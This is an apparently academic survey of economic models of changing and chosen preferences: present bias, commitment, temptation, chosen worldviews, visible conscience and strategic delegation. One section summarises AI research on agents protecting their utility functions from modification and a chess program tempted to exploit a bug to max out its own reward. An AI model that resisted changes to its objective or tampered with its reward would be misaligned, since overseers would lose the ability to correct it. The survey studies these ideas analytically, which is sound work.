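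It is hard to explain why he would do this. Stopping leaves him 5 units worse off by his tastes at the second decision, so keeping his word must be worth at least 5 to him then. If it is, the right-hand column omitted that value, and he never preferred to smoke for life. If it isn't, we can't explain why he stops. McClennen developed the idea mainly for choices between gambles, where the agent has no craving to resist.

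Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song made sailors steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. Theo's equivalent would be a treatment, arranged in advance, that makes him stop after a few years. His best option without it is worth 6, so he would give up as much as 4 units to have it. Hammond calls Odysseus's solution lateral thinking because the rope was not among the options in the original problem. A sophisticated planner chooses the best plan from the options she has thought of, so she may miss a better one. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) uses the same story to motivate a theory of decision problems that grow in ways the agent can't fully model in advance.

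An agent can also restrain its later self in ways that the later self would not welcome. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine Luke, who values his working life and expects that he will one day prefer to retire and go fishing. He might save less now so that the older Luke can't afford to stop working. They discuss Yoaav Isaacs's view that an agent should simply maximise expected utility by its present beliefs and utilities. On that view Luke makes no mistake, although the older Luke would disagree.

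### A game between successive selves

Hammond notes that the sophisticated Theo is in effect in a game with two players, one who decides whether to start and one who decides whether to stop. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari had already generalized this idea in 1973. They treated the person in each period as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

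They also saw that consistent planning can fail to give an answer. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on that work with a four-period example. Each unit of consumption is worth one unit of utility, and the person gives all later consumption half the weight of current consumption. In period 1 she picks a number g between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes 1 − g. In period 2 she chooses between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option gives her 0.4 in period 2 and 1 in each of periods 3 and 4. The risky option gives her 1 in period 2, then a choice in period 3 between consuming g immediately and waiting to consume 1 in period 4.

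1. In period 3 she consumes g at once if it is above 0.5, since that is what 1 unit in period 4 is worth to her.
2. In period 2 the safe option is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. The risky one is worth 1.5 if she will wait in period 3, and at most 1.4 if she won't. So she plays safe only if g is above 0.5.
3. In period 1 she would like her later self to play safe. That gives her 2.2 − g, while a g of 0.5 or less gives her 2 − g, which is at most 1.6. A g of 0.51 is worth 1.69 and a g of 0.501 is worth 1.699, but 0.5 itself is worth only 1.5.

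No plan is best, because she wants the smallest number above 0.5 and no such number exists. The game between selves does have a solution. At exactly 0.5, the player in period 3 is indifferent between waiting and consuming at once. If everyone expects her to consume at once, the player in period 2 chooses the safe option and the player in period 1 gets 1.7.

Games of this kind can also have several equilibria, so what a person does can depend partly on what she expects of herself. Suppose that a week of smoking gives a woman 10 units of pleasure and does later harm worth 12, and that her φ is 0.5. If this week's choice has no effect on her later smoking, she counts the harm as 6 and smokes every week. But suppose she believes that a single lapse would start her smoking for good. Each later week of smoking would leave her 2 units worse off, which adds up to 18 if her weekly β is 0.9. With this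 week's harm, the total loss from a lapse is 30. She counts this as 15, which exceeds the 10 units of pleasure, so she abstains. Her belief is also correct, because after a lapse she would expect to smoke in later weeks whatever she did, and so would choose to smoke each week.

Dong (2025), in *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, derives rules like this by adding present bias to Becker and Murphy's model of addiction. Someone whose past use is low can avoid excessive use only by adopting a bright line, a limit she must not cross. Someone whose past use is heavy can't avoid it. Rules that allow a little use can break down after an unexpected shock, whereas rules of total abstinence survive one. Dong suggests that this may be why over 90 percent of American treatment programmes aim at abstinence. Bright lines also help explain how people can keep resolutions without any special taste for doing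 so.

### Choosing the menu

An observer can't see what people expect of their later selves, so theories of successive selves are hard to test directly. Gul and Pesendorfer start instead from choices between menus, the sets of options from which a person will choose later. In ordinary theory a larger menu is never worse, because nobody has to take the extra options. But suppose Theo values a menu with only "stop in time" at 10, a menu with only "smoke for life" at 0, and a menu with both at 0. If he pays to have the menu with only "stop in time", he reveals that he expects he would choose "smoke for life" if it were available.

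Their main condition, No Compromise, is that a menu formed by merging two others is exactly as good as one of the two. It holds whenever a person cares only about what she will end up choosing. A naive Theo also satisfies it. He values the larger menu at 10 because he expects to stop, so at this point he looks just like someone whose tastes will never change. His ranking of menus shows what he expects, but an observer has to watch his later choices to learn whether he was right.

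In earlier work, Gul and Pesendorfer let options matter even if the person doesn't choose them, because resisting them takes effort. Each option x has a value u(x) in her considered judgment and a temptation value v(x). A menu is worth

the largest u(x) + v(x) on the menu, minus the largest v(y) on the menu

where the last term belongs to the most tempting option. Suppose stopping has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and smoking for life has a u of 0 and a v of 8. With both on the menu, stopping is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and smoking is worth 0 + 8 − 8 = 0. Theo stops as planned, but resisting costs him 8 units, so he would rather never start, which is worth 6. If v is 12 instead, stopping is worth −2 and smoking 0. He smokes, and the menu is worth 0, just as it was when his tastes changed.

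In this version, Theo does not change over time, and a single ranking of menus explains both why he wants the treatment beforehand and why he smokes without it. The two accounts differ on whether the treatment is good for him. If his tastes change, the treatment helps the earlier Theo at the expense of the later one. Strotz concluded from such cases that consumer sovereignty, the principle that people are the judges of their own good, has no meaning for choices over time. If he is instead subject to temptation, he always ranks stopping with no cigarettes to resist first, smoking second and resisting last, so the treatment makes him better off throughout.

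Choices can't show whether a person's tastes change or stay fixed while the person feels temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that temptation preferences can reproduce any finite set of choices that a sophisticated person with changing tastes would make. For example, either account fits the phone users who gave up money for time limits. Stigler and Becker keep tastes fixed by adding music capital as a variable, and Gul and Pesendorfer do so by adding the menu of available options.

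### Why an agent would keep its objective

Theo and Odysseus guard their present tastes because a later self with other tastes would serve the present ones badly. The same reasoning applies to any agent that plans ahead. Let U be the agent's present objective, which ranks every plan it could follow from tomorrow onwards, and let P be the highest-ranked plan. If the agent keeps U, its later self will follow P. If it adopts another objective, its later self will follow the best plan under that objective, which U can't rank above P. Judged by U, the change therefore never brings a gain, and it brings a loss whenever the later self makes choices that U ranks lower. This is why Ines, judging by her present tastes, would turn down even painless opera lectures.

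The argument assumes that the agent judges its successor by U, its present standard. Ines would enrol if she judged by the later one. The argument also assumes that the agent foresees what the change will do. Paul ignored his habits, so he never decided to become someone who needs $133 worth of restaurant meals.

Keeping the objective must also be possible. Once Theo starts smoking, his tastes will change whether he likes it or not, so he can't keep his present ones. A pill that made him hate cigarettes later would change his later tastes to serve his present ones, raising his result, judged by his present tastes, from 0 to 10.

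The argument also fails, less obviously, when the objective depends on the date from which the agent judges. The woman with $100 has the same formula every year, with a φ of 0.5, and that formula makes her abandon her plan. Today she would like next year's self to have a φ of 1, because that self would divide the remaining money equally, as she now intends. The argument holds only for objectives that rank the remaining plans in the same order at every date, as in Strotz's harmony case.

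It also assumes that U ranks only what happens, not which tastes the agent has. Broome's academic, who would rather be someone who values knowledge, cares about his tastes as well as his circumstances. Someone who wished to love opera could accept the lectures by her present standard.

Finally, the argument assumes that an objective affects the world only through the choices it leads to. But wanting badly to fall asleep may keep a person awake, so she would sleep more if she cared less. Other people may also treat an agent differently if they can see what it wants.

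### The same argument for artificial agents

Researchers in artificial intelligence have applied this reasoning to machines that could rewrite their own programs. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would protect their utility functions from modification. An agent that loves books, for example, would resist becoming one that enjoys burning them. He described three exceptions:

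- A utility function may concern itself. A system that values only the time during which its utility function is zero everywhere has to adopt that function, after which it has no reason to do anything.
- Storing the function may use up so much of the system's resources that it pays to delete parts it will probably never need.
- A system may gain by showing an opponent a changed function, such as one that includes a desire for costly revenge.

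Omohundro thought that the first two would be rare in practice.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns the argument into a theorem and shows where it fails. The paper's agent can replace its utility function at any step without penalty. In one example, a program earns a reward for playing chess well and discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to the maximum of 1, whatever happens on the board. Suppose it earns 0.5 per period by playing, but would play carelessly and earn only 0.1 after using the bug. Suppose also that β is 0.9, so a steady income is worth ten times its amount per period. Whether the program uses the bug depends on how it values the future.

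| | Value of leaving the function alone | Value of using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic: judges the future by the function it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant: judges by its present function, but doesn't foresee that it will play differently | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic: judges by its present function and foresees the change in its play | 5 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug, the ignorant agent is indifferent and may use it by accident, and only the realistic agent always declines. In 2012 Bill Hibbard showed that a realistic agent has at least one best policy that leaves it unmodified. Everitt and colleagues later proved that all its best policies essentially do the same. It may still accept harmless changes, such as code that runs faster and makes the same choices.

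The theorem's assumptions rule out most of the failures described above. The agent discounts at a constant rate and always picks the best available action. Its utility doesn't depend on which utility function it has, and the environment can't react to changes inside the agent, so a taste for revenge can't deter opponents.

In 2021 Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak dropped the assumption that the agent always picks the best action. If an agent that makes small mistakes makes one while changing its own objective, its successor pursues the altered objective and can make further mistakes. They showed that the agent's performance, judged by the original objective, can deteriorate exponentially. Errors in the agent's model of its environment or in its discount factor do not compound like this.

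## Choosing the outlook from which one judges

The hedonistic chess program judged its future by the utility function it would have then, while the realistic program used the one it already had. A person might give some weight to each. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models people who do this and who also choose their own worldview, a utility function by which they then judge their experiences. Mindset flexibility is the degree to which a person judges the future by the worldview she expects to hold then, rather than by her present one.

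### One formula for both standards

Each period the person takes whatever action is best by her present worldview, and then picks the worldview she will hold next period. Changing is free and takes no lectures or practice. If her present worldview is α, she values taking action x later, under worldview α′, at

(1 − λ)·U(α′, x) + λ·U(α, x)

She also discounts each further period by β. The weight on her present worldview is λ, between 0 and 1, so a high λ means low flexibility. The formula is the later standard at λ = 0 and the present standard at λ = 1.

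Suppose Ines can become an opera lover by deciding to. She would then spend her $200 on two dinners and two opera nights, which are worth 33 by the new worldview and 25 by her present one. A month of that life is worth 33 − 8λ to her today, compared with the 26 she gets now. If she had to change completely or not at all, she would change when λ is below 0.875. Like any choice between tastes, this comparison assumes that the two worldviews' utilities are on the same scale.

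She can also mix worldviews. If she is one-third opera lover, she gets a third of the opera lover's utility from each evening plus two-thirds of her present utility. Three dinners and one opera night are then worth 27.7 to her, and so are two of each. Above one-third, she starts to prefer more opera. An unmixed worldview is called pure.

She can't bind her later selves, who will choose their own worldviews. As in the games between successive selves, the solution is an equilibrium. Here, an equilibrium is a rule for choosing the next worldview given the present one, such that she never gains by departing from it.

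### Going all the way at once

Felix spends every Friday either at a prayer meeting or at a party. He is partly devout and partly a partygoer. A prayer meeting is worth 1 to someone purely devout and −3 to a pure partygoer, and a party is worth the reverse.

If he is 60 percent devout and λ is 0.6, a week of prayer as a fully devout man is worth 0.04 to him, and a week of parties as a full partygoer is worth −0.44. He becomes fully devout the next week and stays that way. He gains nothing by stopping at 80 percent, because he would still go to the prayer meeting but enjoy it less, and his present opinion of the meeting would be the same. In their online appendix, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) prove that in such cases everyone moves to a pure worldview within one period, and the starting mixture determines which one. Here the dividing line is an even mixture. *The Formation of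 Religious Beliefs and Preferences* (2021) takes Paul's conversion on the road to Damascus, which turned a persecutor of early Christians into one of them, as the archetype of a change in preferences. Bernheim and colleagues' theory can produce a change that sudden, but only as a decision, whereas Paul described something that happened to him.

Suppose parties are worth 2 to a partygoer instead of 1. A fully devout Felix gets 1 a week, and becoming a partygoer is worth 2(1 − λ) − 3λ, or 2 − 5λ. If λ is 0.1, he converts, since 1.5 is more than 1. If λ is above 0.2, he stays devout for good, although he knows that he would be happier as a partygoer, judged by a partygoer's outlook. Bernheim and colleagues prove in general that a person with a pure worldview keeps it if λ is high enough, provided that the action she takes under that worldview is worth more to her than it would be under any other.

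### Sliding towards a happier outlook

Ines's present taste fails the condition. Her usual month of three dinners and one opera night is worth 26 to her but would be worth 31 to an opera lover, who enjoys the opera night more. In Bernheim and colleagues' terms, the opera lover's worldview "happiness-dominates" hers. They prove that everyone eventually adopts such a worldview, though perhaps gradually, for any λ strictly between 0 and 1.

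The table follows from their formulas with β at 0.9 a month. Ines starts with her present taste and no mixture.

| λ | What a month as a full opera lover is worth to her today | Month in which she becomes one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29.0 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 26.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 25.8 | 32 |
| 0.95 | 25.4 | 47 |

At 0.85 she first becomes one-third opera lover. She still has three dinners and one opera night but enjoys them more, so that month is worth 26.25 by her present standard. This is slightly better than being a full opera lover, so she would like to stop there. But once she is one-third opera lover, her present standard has changed too. Staying put is now worth 27.7 a month and converting fully is worth 28.5, so she goes on.

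When β is 0.9, she would refuse a complete and immediate conversion, which is worth 25.8 to her, against 26 if she refuses. She still converts gradually, over 32 months. A small share of the opera lover's outlook makes her usual evenings more pleasant straight away without changing her habits, so she adopts about 7 percent in the first month. Her share stays below 9 percent for more than two years, then rises to 14 percent, a third, and finally 100 percent within about three months. She foresees this outcome and dislikes it, but a loss 32 months away counts for about 3 percent of what it would count today.

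This seriously limits the argument that a foresighted agent keeps its objective. Ines gives nine-tenths of the weight to her present taste at each step and still loses the taste she started with, because the present taste she protects is a little different each time.

### People who expect their next choice to last

Ines foresees every step, but many people presumably don't. Bernheim and colleagues also describe naive people, who pick a worldview for next period and wrongly expect to keep it. Lena likes walking, but she could come to see her weekends as a jogger or marathon runner does.

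| | Walking | Jogging | Marathons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena as a walker | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| As a jogger | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| As a marathon runner | 2 | 9 | 18 |

Let λ be 0.5. To Lena the walker, life as a jogger is worth 11, life as a marathon runner is worth 9, and her present life is worth 10. She becomes a jogger and expects to remain one. To Lena the jogger, life as a marathon runner is worth 15 and her present life is worth 14, so she becomes a marathon runner, which she would have refused to do at the start. If she had foreseen the second change, she would have compared 11 for one period and 9 in every later period with 10 in every period. Unless she discounted heavily, she would have preferred to remain a walker.

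Bernheim and colleagues prove that naive people never return to an activity they have left in cases like Lena's, where each activity has a worldview that leads people to choose it and also makes it worth more than it would be under any other worldview. A person who switches always gets more from the new activity, judged by her new worldview, than she got from the old one, judged by her old worldview. Lena's figures rise from 10 to 14 to 18. If the number of activities is finite, the switching must eventually stop.

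An intermediate outlook can also lead a foresighted person to one she would not adopt directly. Suppose Greta values evenings at home at 10 and travel at 0, while a keen traveller values travel at 20 and evenings at home at 0. If λ is 0.8, becoming a traveller is worth only 4 to her, so she stays as she is. Now suppose she could also adopt an easygoing outlook, under which home is worth 12 and travel 14. Adopting a little of it makes her enjoy evenings at home more, just as a little of the opera lover's outlook improved Ines's dinners. Bernheim and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which someone like Greta moves step by step towards the easygoing outlook and then becomes a traveller.

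But the far outlook can also make the intermediate one less attractive. If an easygoing person values home at 12 and travel at 8, and no one can become a traveller, Greta becomes easygoing at once. If she can become a traveller and λ is 0.5, she would move on to travel once she was easygoing. In that case, if travel is worth −18 to her now and β is 0.9, the proof implies that she keeps at least part of her old outlook for the next five periods.

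### Bans, jobs and gambles

Bernheim and colleagues apply the theory to temporary policies. Suppose Felix again has equal peaks of 1 and is fully devout, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.9 a week. The authorities ban prayer meetings for a known number of weeks, so he has to go to the party. He can stay devout enough to return to prayer afterwards, which means hating every party, or he can become a partygoer now. A 14-week ban is long enough that he converts immediately. He stays a partygoer when the ban ends, because that outlook also perpetuates itself. A tax or subsidy that changes what people do for the same number of weeks has the same effect. If the ban instead has a fixed probability of ending each week, he may change gradually, and how far he has changed when it ends determines whether he then moves back toward devotion or on toward partygoing.

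Lasting effects of temporary policies do not prove the theory of chosen preferences, since an ordinary stock of habit can also produce them, as it did for Nora after her stressful year. The two explanations differ in timing. If Felix chooses his preferences, he becomes a partygoer in the first week because he expects a long ban, and he would remain one even if the authorities unexpectedly cancelled it after that week. If his tastes depended only on a stock of habit, one week of extra parties would hardly change them.

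Something a person can't avoid may also change her outlook. Suppose again that parties are worth 2 to a partygoer, and that Felix's job takes him to one party a week in addition to whatever he does on Friday evening. If he is devout and spends Friday in prayer, he gets 1 − 3 = −2 in total. If he were a partygoer and still spent Friday in prayer, he would get −3 + 2 = −1, so the partygoer's outlook is the happier one even if he goes on praying. With the job he ends up a partygoer at any λ below 1, though slowly if λ is high, whereas without it he would stay devout at any λ above 0.2.

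The last application is to gambling. Suppose changing one's outlook takes a fixed effort. People don't make that effort when the stakes are small, so they judge a small gamble by the outlook they already have. When the stakes are large, they expect to adjust, for instance by learning to live on less or to enjoy having more, and this makes them less afraid of risk. In an example consistent with the formulas, a person whose risk aversion is 3 on the usual scale for small gambles has a risk aversion between 2 and 3 for large ones, closer to 3 the higher her λ.

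The 2021 article is right to offer all this only as "potential explanations for a variety of observed phenomena". The propositions show which patterns the theory could explain, but most of those patterns have other explanations, so they give the theory little support.

### When a compromise lasts for ever

Felix and Ines always ended up with a pure outlook. Bernheim and colleagues conjectured in a footnote that people with low mindset flexibility would generally end up with one too, however many worldviews and actions there were. Liu (2026), in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*, refutes this with an example that adds one action.

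Give Felix the option of staying at home on Fridays, which is worth 0 to him under both outlooks.

| | Home | Prayer | Party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Partygoer | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Felix starts as an even mixture. He values either kind of evening out at −1 and stays at home. If he became fully devout, each later Friday would be worth 1 by the new outlook and −1 by his present one, or

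(1 − λ)·1 + λ·(−1) = 1 − 2λ

If λ is below 1/2, this is positive and he converts to one side or the other after a week. If λ is above 1/2, he stays at home for ever.

1. Judged from the even mixture, any future Friday spent out is worth at most 1 − 2λ, which is negative. A Friday at home is worth 0. So the value of his whole future is at most 0.
2. He can always keep his present outlook for one more week, which gives him 0 next Friday, and then go on as he would have done. If his future were worth less than 0, postponing it by a week would be an improvement. So in equilibrium it is worth at least 0.
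3. His future is therefore worth exactly 0, and every Friday in it has to be one at home.

His mixture may still drift, but it always stays between a quarter and three-quarters devout. If Felix starts out fully devout or a full partygoer, he still keeps that outlook at every λ between 0 and 1. Bernheim and colleagues' result that pure worldviews last doesn't imply that everybody reaches one. Low flexibility, which was supposed to push people towards purity, keeps Felix in the middle.

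Whether someone stays at home for good depends on where they start. At λ = 2/3, anyone between three-eighths and five-eighths devout does. This can happen even when the two sides aren't equally attractive. If parties are worth 2 to a partygoer and −5 to the devout, and nothing else changes, an evenly mixed Felix still stays at home whenever λ is above 4/7. Compromise is easier to sustain with more outlooks. If each evening is worth 1 under its own outlook and −3 under the others, the threshold for λ falls from 0.5 with two outlooks to 0.375 with three and about 0.28 with ten.

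### Exact ties and near-ties

The example depends on a tie, because home is worth exactly 0 under both outlooks. Liu proves that a person can keep returning close to a mixed worldview in the long run only if there is a tie of this kind. Every outlook in the mixture must give the same value to each action that is best there, and no other outlook may value it more highly. If each action that anyone would choose has a single worldview under which it is worth most, every stationary equilibrium (one in which the choice depends only on the present worldview) leads to a pure worldview. This holds at every λ strictly between 0 and 1, so flexibility alone doesn't determine whether a worldview stays mixed. An earlier working paper by Bernheim and colleagues assumed there were no ties between worldviews, and under that assumption people end up with pure worldviews.

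To see why a tie matters, suppose an evening at home is worth 0.01 more to the devout than to a partygoer. If Felix becomes slightly more devout, he still stays at home and enjoys it slightly more, so the change is no worse when judged by his present outlook. His evenings at home now play the same role as Ines's dinners, and he ends up pure.

But he may take a very long time. Liu calculates a bound on how soon he could first go out if every number in the table may be off by a small amount. For Felix as an even mixture, with λ at 0.75 and β at 0.9 a week, the bound gives these dates.

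| Largest error in any of the numbers | He can't go out before week |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 32 |
| 0.0001 | 54 |

Each time the errors shrink by a factor of ten, Felix stays at home for at least about 22 more weeks. Someone who watched him for a year could not tell whether he would compromise forever or eventually convert.

If we drew all the utilities at random, the chance of an exact tie would be zero. Liu answers that a neutral outside option may really be worth the same whatever a person's outlook, so a tie need not be an accident. This is reasonable for an evening at home, though perhaps not for many other compromises. A political moderate's policies, for instance, are unlikely to please both extremes equally. The near-tie result seems more useful than the exact one because it doesn't depend on a coincidence and still predicts that people compromise for long periods.

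Liu also shows that the utility people experience settles down, with or without ties. The discounted average of a person's utility from now on, with each period judged by the worldview she holds in it, never falls along an equilibrium path. Ines's months are worth 26 now and 33 at the end. This doesn't prove that she is better off, because the worldview she judges by changes along the way.

These results apply only to equilibria that exist, and one of Liu's examples has no equilibrium in which people choose without randomising. Two actions are tied at the worldview under which both are worth most, and a person who holds that worldview will take only one of them. Someone who prefers the other action wants to get as near to that worldview as possible without reaching it. The spender had the same problem when she wanted the smallest number above 0.5. The guarantee holds again in cases like Lena's,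 where each activity has its own worldview, if λ is high enough. For her numbers, λ must be above two-thirds, and she then keeps walking whether or not she is naive.

### Where the weight comes from

Almost everything in the theory depends on λ. Ines becomes an opera lover in two months if λ is 0.85 and in 32 months if it is 0.9. Yet the theory treats λ as a given trait, as Becker and Murphy treated Nora's impatience.

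Bernheim and colleagues consider a person who can choose her own λ for later periods as well as her worldview. They find that someone like Ines makes herself as inflexible as she can when she picks an outlook under which she would still strictly prefer her present evenings. Suppose her λ is 0.87. If it were fixed, she would become an opera lover in two months. If she can raise it to as much as 0.95 from next month on, she does so, and the change takes 46 months. She wants the pleasanter dinners without the extra opera nights, and a more inflexible later self will put off the opera nights for longer. Her inflexibility serves as a commitment device, although here it only delays the outcome.

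This doesn't explain where λ comes from, because she uses her present λ to choose the next one. Her first λ has to come from something outside the theory, perhaps upbringing or temperament.

Measuring λ is also hard. If Ines refuses a free and instant change, her λ may be above 0.875, or she may rate the life of an opera lover lower than the table assumes. Comparing small and large gambles, as the risk application suggests, avoids this problem, but it requires assuming particular formulas for utility and that people have no other reasons to treat small gambles differently.

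A better test would use a change of taste that she can't control. Suppose Ines knows that she will be an opera lover next month whatever she does, and has to book her evenings today. A second opera night gains her 2 units by her later taste and loses her 1 by her present taste, so she books it if λ is below 2/3. Adding a constant to the utility from either taste wouldn't change her choice. Economists would still need a common unit for the two tastes, but they wouldn't need to know which life is better overall.

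Even then they would have to rule out projection bias, whose formula also averages present and later utility, with θ in place of λ. Someone with a θ of 0.8 and someone with a λ of 0.8 would make the same booking. The researcher could tell them apart by asking each what she will want on the night. The first would say that she will probably still prefer dinner. The second would say that she will want the opera but is booking the restaurant anyway. The phone users, whose forecasts were accurate, answered more like the second, so their behaviour may reflect a high λ instead of projection bias.

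## Tastes chosen for their effect on other people

An agent that judges the future by its present objective usually has good reason to keep that objective. But if other people can see what it wants, and would treat it better if it wanted something else, it may achieve more of its present objective by giving that objective up.

Thomas Schelling described a problem of this kind in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his victim, but he is afraid she will go to the police. She promises not to. Both know she will have no reason to keep the promise once she is free, so he keeps her. Schelling's remedy was for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, so that he could expose her if she talked. It would work just as well if he could see that breaking a promise would make her miserable. That taste would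 restrain her later, but she would want it for its effect on the kidnapper.

### A conscience that other people can see

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether the self-interested person of economics textbooks would want a conscience. His example is blushing. A blush can embarrass a liar by giving away the lie, but being known as a blusher helps when other people are deciding whom to trust. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, summarises the wider theory from Frank's 1988 book, in which guilt keeps people from cheating when they would gain by it, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

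In Frank's model, people form pairs for a joint venture in which either partner can cheat without being punished. Honest people never cheat and dishonest people always do. Everyone has a visible marker, such as posture, breathing or facial movement, that tends to differ between the two types but doesn't separate them perfectly.

The numbers in this simplified version are made up. Two honest partners earn 4 each. A cheat with an honest partner earns 6, and the partner earns nothing. Two cheats earn 2 each, which is also what anyone can earn alone. 90 percent of honest people look honest, and so do 30 percent of cheats.

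When cheats are rare, most people who look shifty are honest, so everybody finds a partner. Cheats then earn 2 more than honest people, and their numbers grow. Once they make up more than an eighth of the population, a shifty-looking person is more likely than not to be a cheat. Honest people then refuse to work with anyone who looks shifty, so most cheats have to work alone. Honest people now earn about 3.6 on average and cheats about 3.1, so the share of honest people rises again. The population settles at seven honest people for every cheat. Frank's own model also leads to a mixture of the two.

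A selfish person in such a population would gain by acquiring a conscience whenever cheats are slightly too common, provided that her appearance changed too. But with these payoffs, honest people can come out ahead only if they look honest more than twice as often as cheats do. Their starting share also matters. If fewer than half of the population is honest at the start, cheats earn more even with the 90 and 30 percent marker, and the honest share shrinks until honest people stop entering joint ventures.

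### Looking honest without being honest

Frank's model assumes that nobody looks honest and cheats anyway, though such a person would do better than everyone else in this population. Biologists illustrate the problem with a hypothetical gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to anyone else who has one. A mutation that kept the beard but not the kindness would spread until the beard no longer identified kind people.

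His defence is that a single emotion produces both the honest behaviour and the visible sign, so a person can't easily have one without the other. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, object that a hard-to-fake sign isn't enough, because any mutation that let cheats fake it easily would still spread. They suggest that an endless contest between deceivers and suspicious observers could also produce much cooperation with occasional exploitation.

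*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) accepts that emotions can commit people, but only in assurance games, where anyone who expects a partner to be honest wants to be honest too. Frank's venture would be an assurance game if cheating an honest partner paid 3 instead of 6, because being honest with that partner pays 4. A visible emotion would then only have to reassure the partner. With the payoff at 6, reassurance makes cheating more tempting.

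### How well people judge strangers

Frank tested the idea with Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan in 1993. Their 99 participants talked in groups of three for half an hour, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the joint venture. Players earned $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned $3 and the partner got nothing. The participants' 198 predictions about each other's choices were more accurate than chance.

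Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments of this type. They found no sign of accuracy in the first, a small effect in the second and a large one in the third. They pooled all six known studies, with about 700 participants, and estimated an odds ratio of 2.19, with a margin of error from 1.34 to 3.57. The odds that a player predicted cooperation were therefore a little over twice as high when the partner was going to cooperate. For example, if people expect cooperation from 60 percent of defectors, they expect it from about 77 percent of cooperators.

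So people can judge strangers to some extent, but their accuracy falls far short of the two-to-one difference that honesty requires in the example above. *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005) reports that laboratory subjects predicted each other's choices better than chance, but that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect the same in return. Frank (2005) replied to that paper in *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*. He had proposed that economists should add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hold people back in the competition for resources. The selfish players' higher earnings suggest that, among strangers, a conscience may fail this test.

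The experiments are a hard test of Frank's theory, though. In the theory, honest people gain by refusing to deal with those they distrust, but participants in Sparks and colleagues' studies could not refuse to play. People outside the laboratory also have months or years to judge a business partner, and can ask others about them.

Accuracy in predicting cooperation also seems to depend on knowing about the game in advance. Manson and colleagues had 105 students chat in threes for ten minutes and only then told them about the game. The students guessed 109 of 206 decisions correctly, compared with 108.1 expected by chance. Most seem to have judged others by themselves, since 87 percent of their guesses about a partner matched what they had just done to that partner. Allowing for this, they were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a test of callous and manipulative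 traits. Players who know about the game beforehand can ask each other for promises, so they may be detecting a lie about the next half hour instead of a lasting character trait.

### Two firms and a taste for output

Firms can show their aims more easily than people can, because they can write them into contracts. Suppose two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 1 − Q, where Q is their total output, and production costs nothing. Each firm chooses its output to maximise its own profit. If B produces q, A's best output is (1 − q)/2. The same rule holds for B, so each produces 1/3.

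Now let A acquire a taste for output, so that each unit it sells is worth b to it on top of the price. A's best output rises to (1 + b − q)/2. B can see this and cuts back, because A's extra output lowers the price. A's actual profit, leaving out its enjoyment of output, is

(1 + 2b)(1 − b)/9

A's profit is largest when its taste is worth b = 1/4 per unit. If B also has a taste, worth b′ per unit, A's best choice is b = (1 − b′)/4. When both firms choose their tastes, each chooses 1/5.

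| | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both want only profit | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Only A has a taste for output (1/4) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Both have a taste for output (1/5) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A's taste makes it produce more than would maximize its profit given B's output, and it earns more profit as a result. But B can adopt such a taste too, so the choice of tastes is a prisoner's dilemma. When both firms adopt one, each earns 0.08 instead of 0.111, and a firm that dropped its taste alone would earn only 0.071.

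The owners can do this without changing their own aims, by hiring managers and paying them a bonus for output. John Vickers showed in 1985 that an owner who wants profit can gain by giving a manager some other goal, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked out the contracts competing owners would give their managers. When firms compete by choosing quantities, each manager gets more for an extra unit than that unit adds to the firm's profit. Owners distort their managers' goals less if they are uncertain about costs when they write the contracts, and more if the two firms' costs tend to move together.

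When firms with slightly different products compete by setting prices, Fershtman and Judd found the reverse, with managers getting less than the marginal profit. Suppose firms A and B each sell 1 minus their own price plus half their rival's price, again at no cost. If both maximize profit, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444. If A's manager loses 0.09 for each unit sold, A charges 0.714, and B raises its price to 0.679 in response. A's profit rises slightly to 0.446 and B's to 0.460. If both owners choose the best penalty, each firm earns 0.463, more than when both maximize profit, but their customers pay higher prices.

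### Tastes that competition selects

A taste can spread without anyone choosing it. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, in which people act on their preferences, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs become more common. People with such preferences may have more children who inherit or learn them, or others may copy successful people.

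Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that this process generally doesn't leave only people who want exactly what makes them successful. In almost every game with continuous choices, and for almost every way of distorting a player's goals, some amount of the distortion makes the player more successful if others can see it. The proof relies on a small distortion having two effects of different sizes. It makes the player choose slightly worse, which does almost no harm near the best choice, and it changes what the other players do, roughly in proportion to the distortion.

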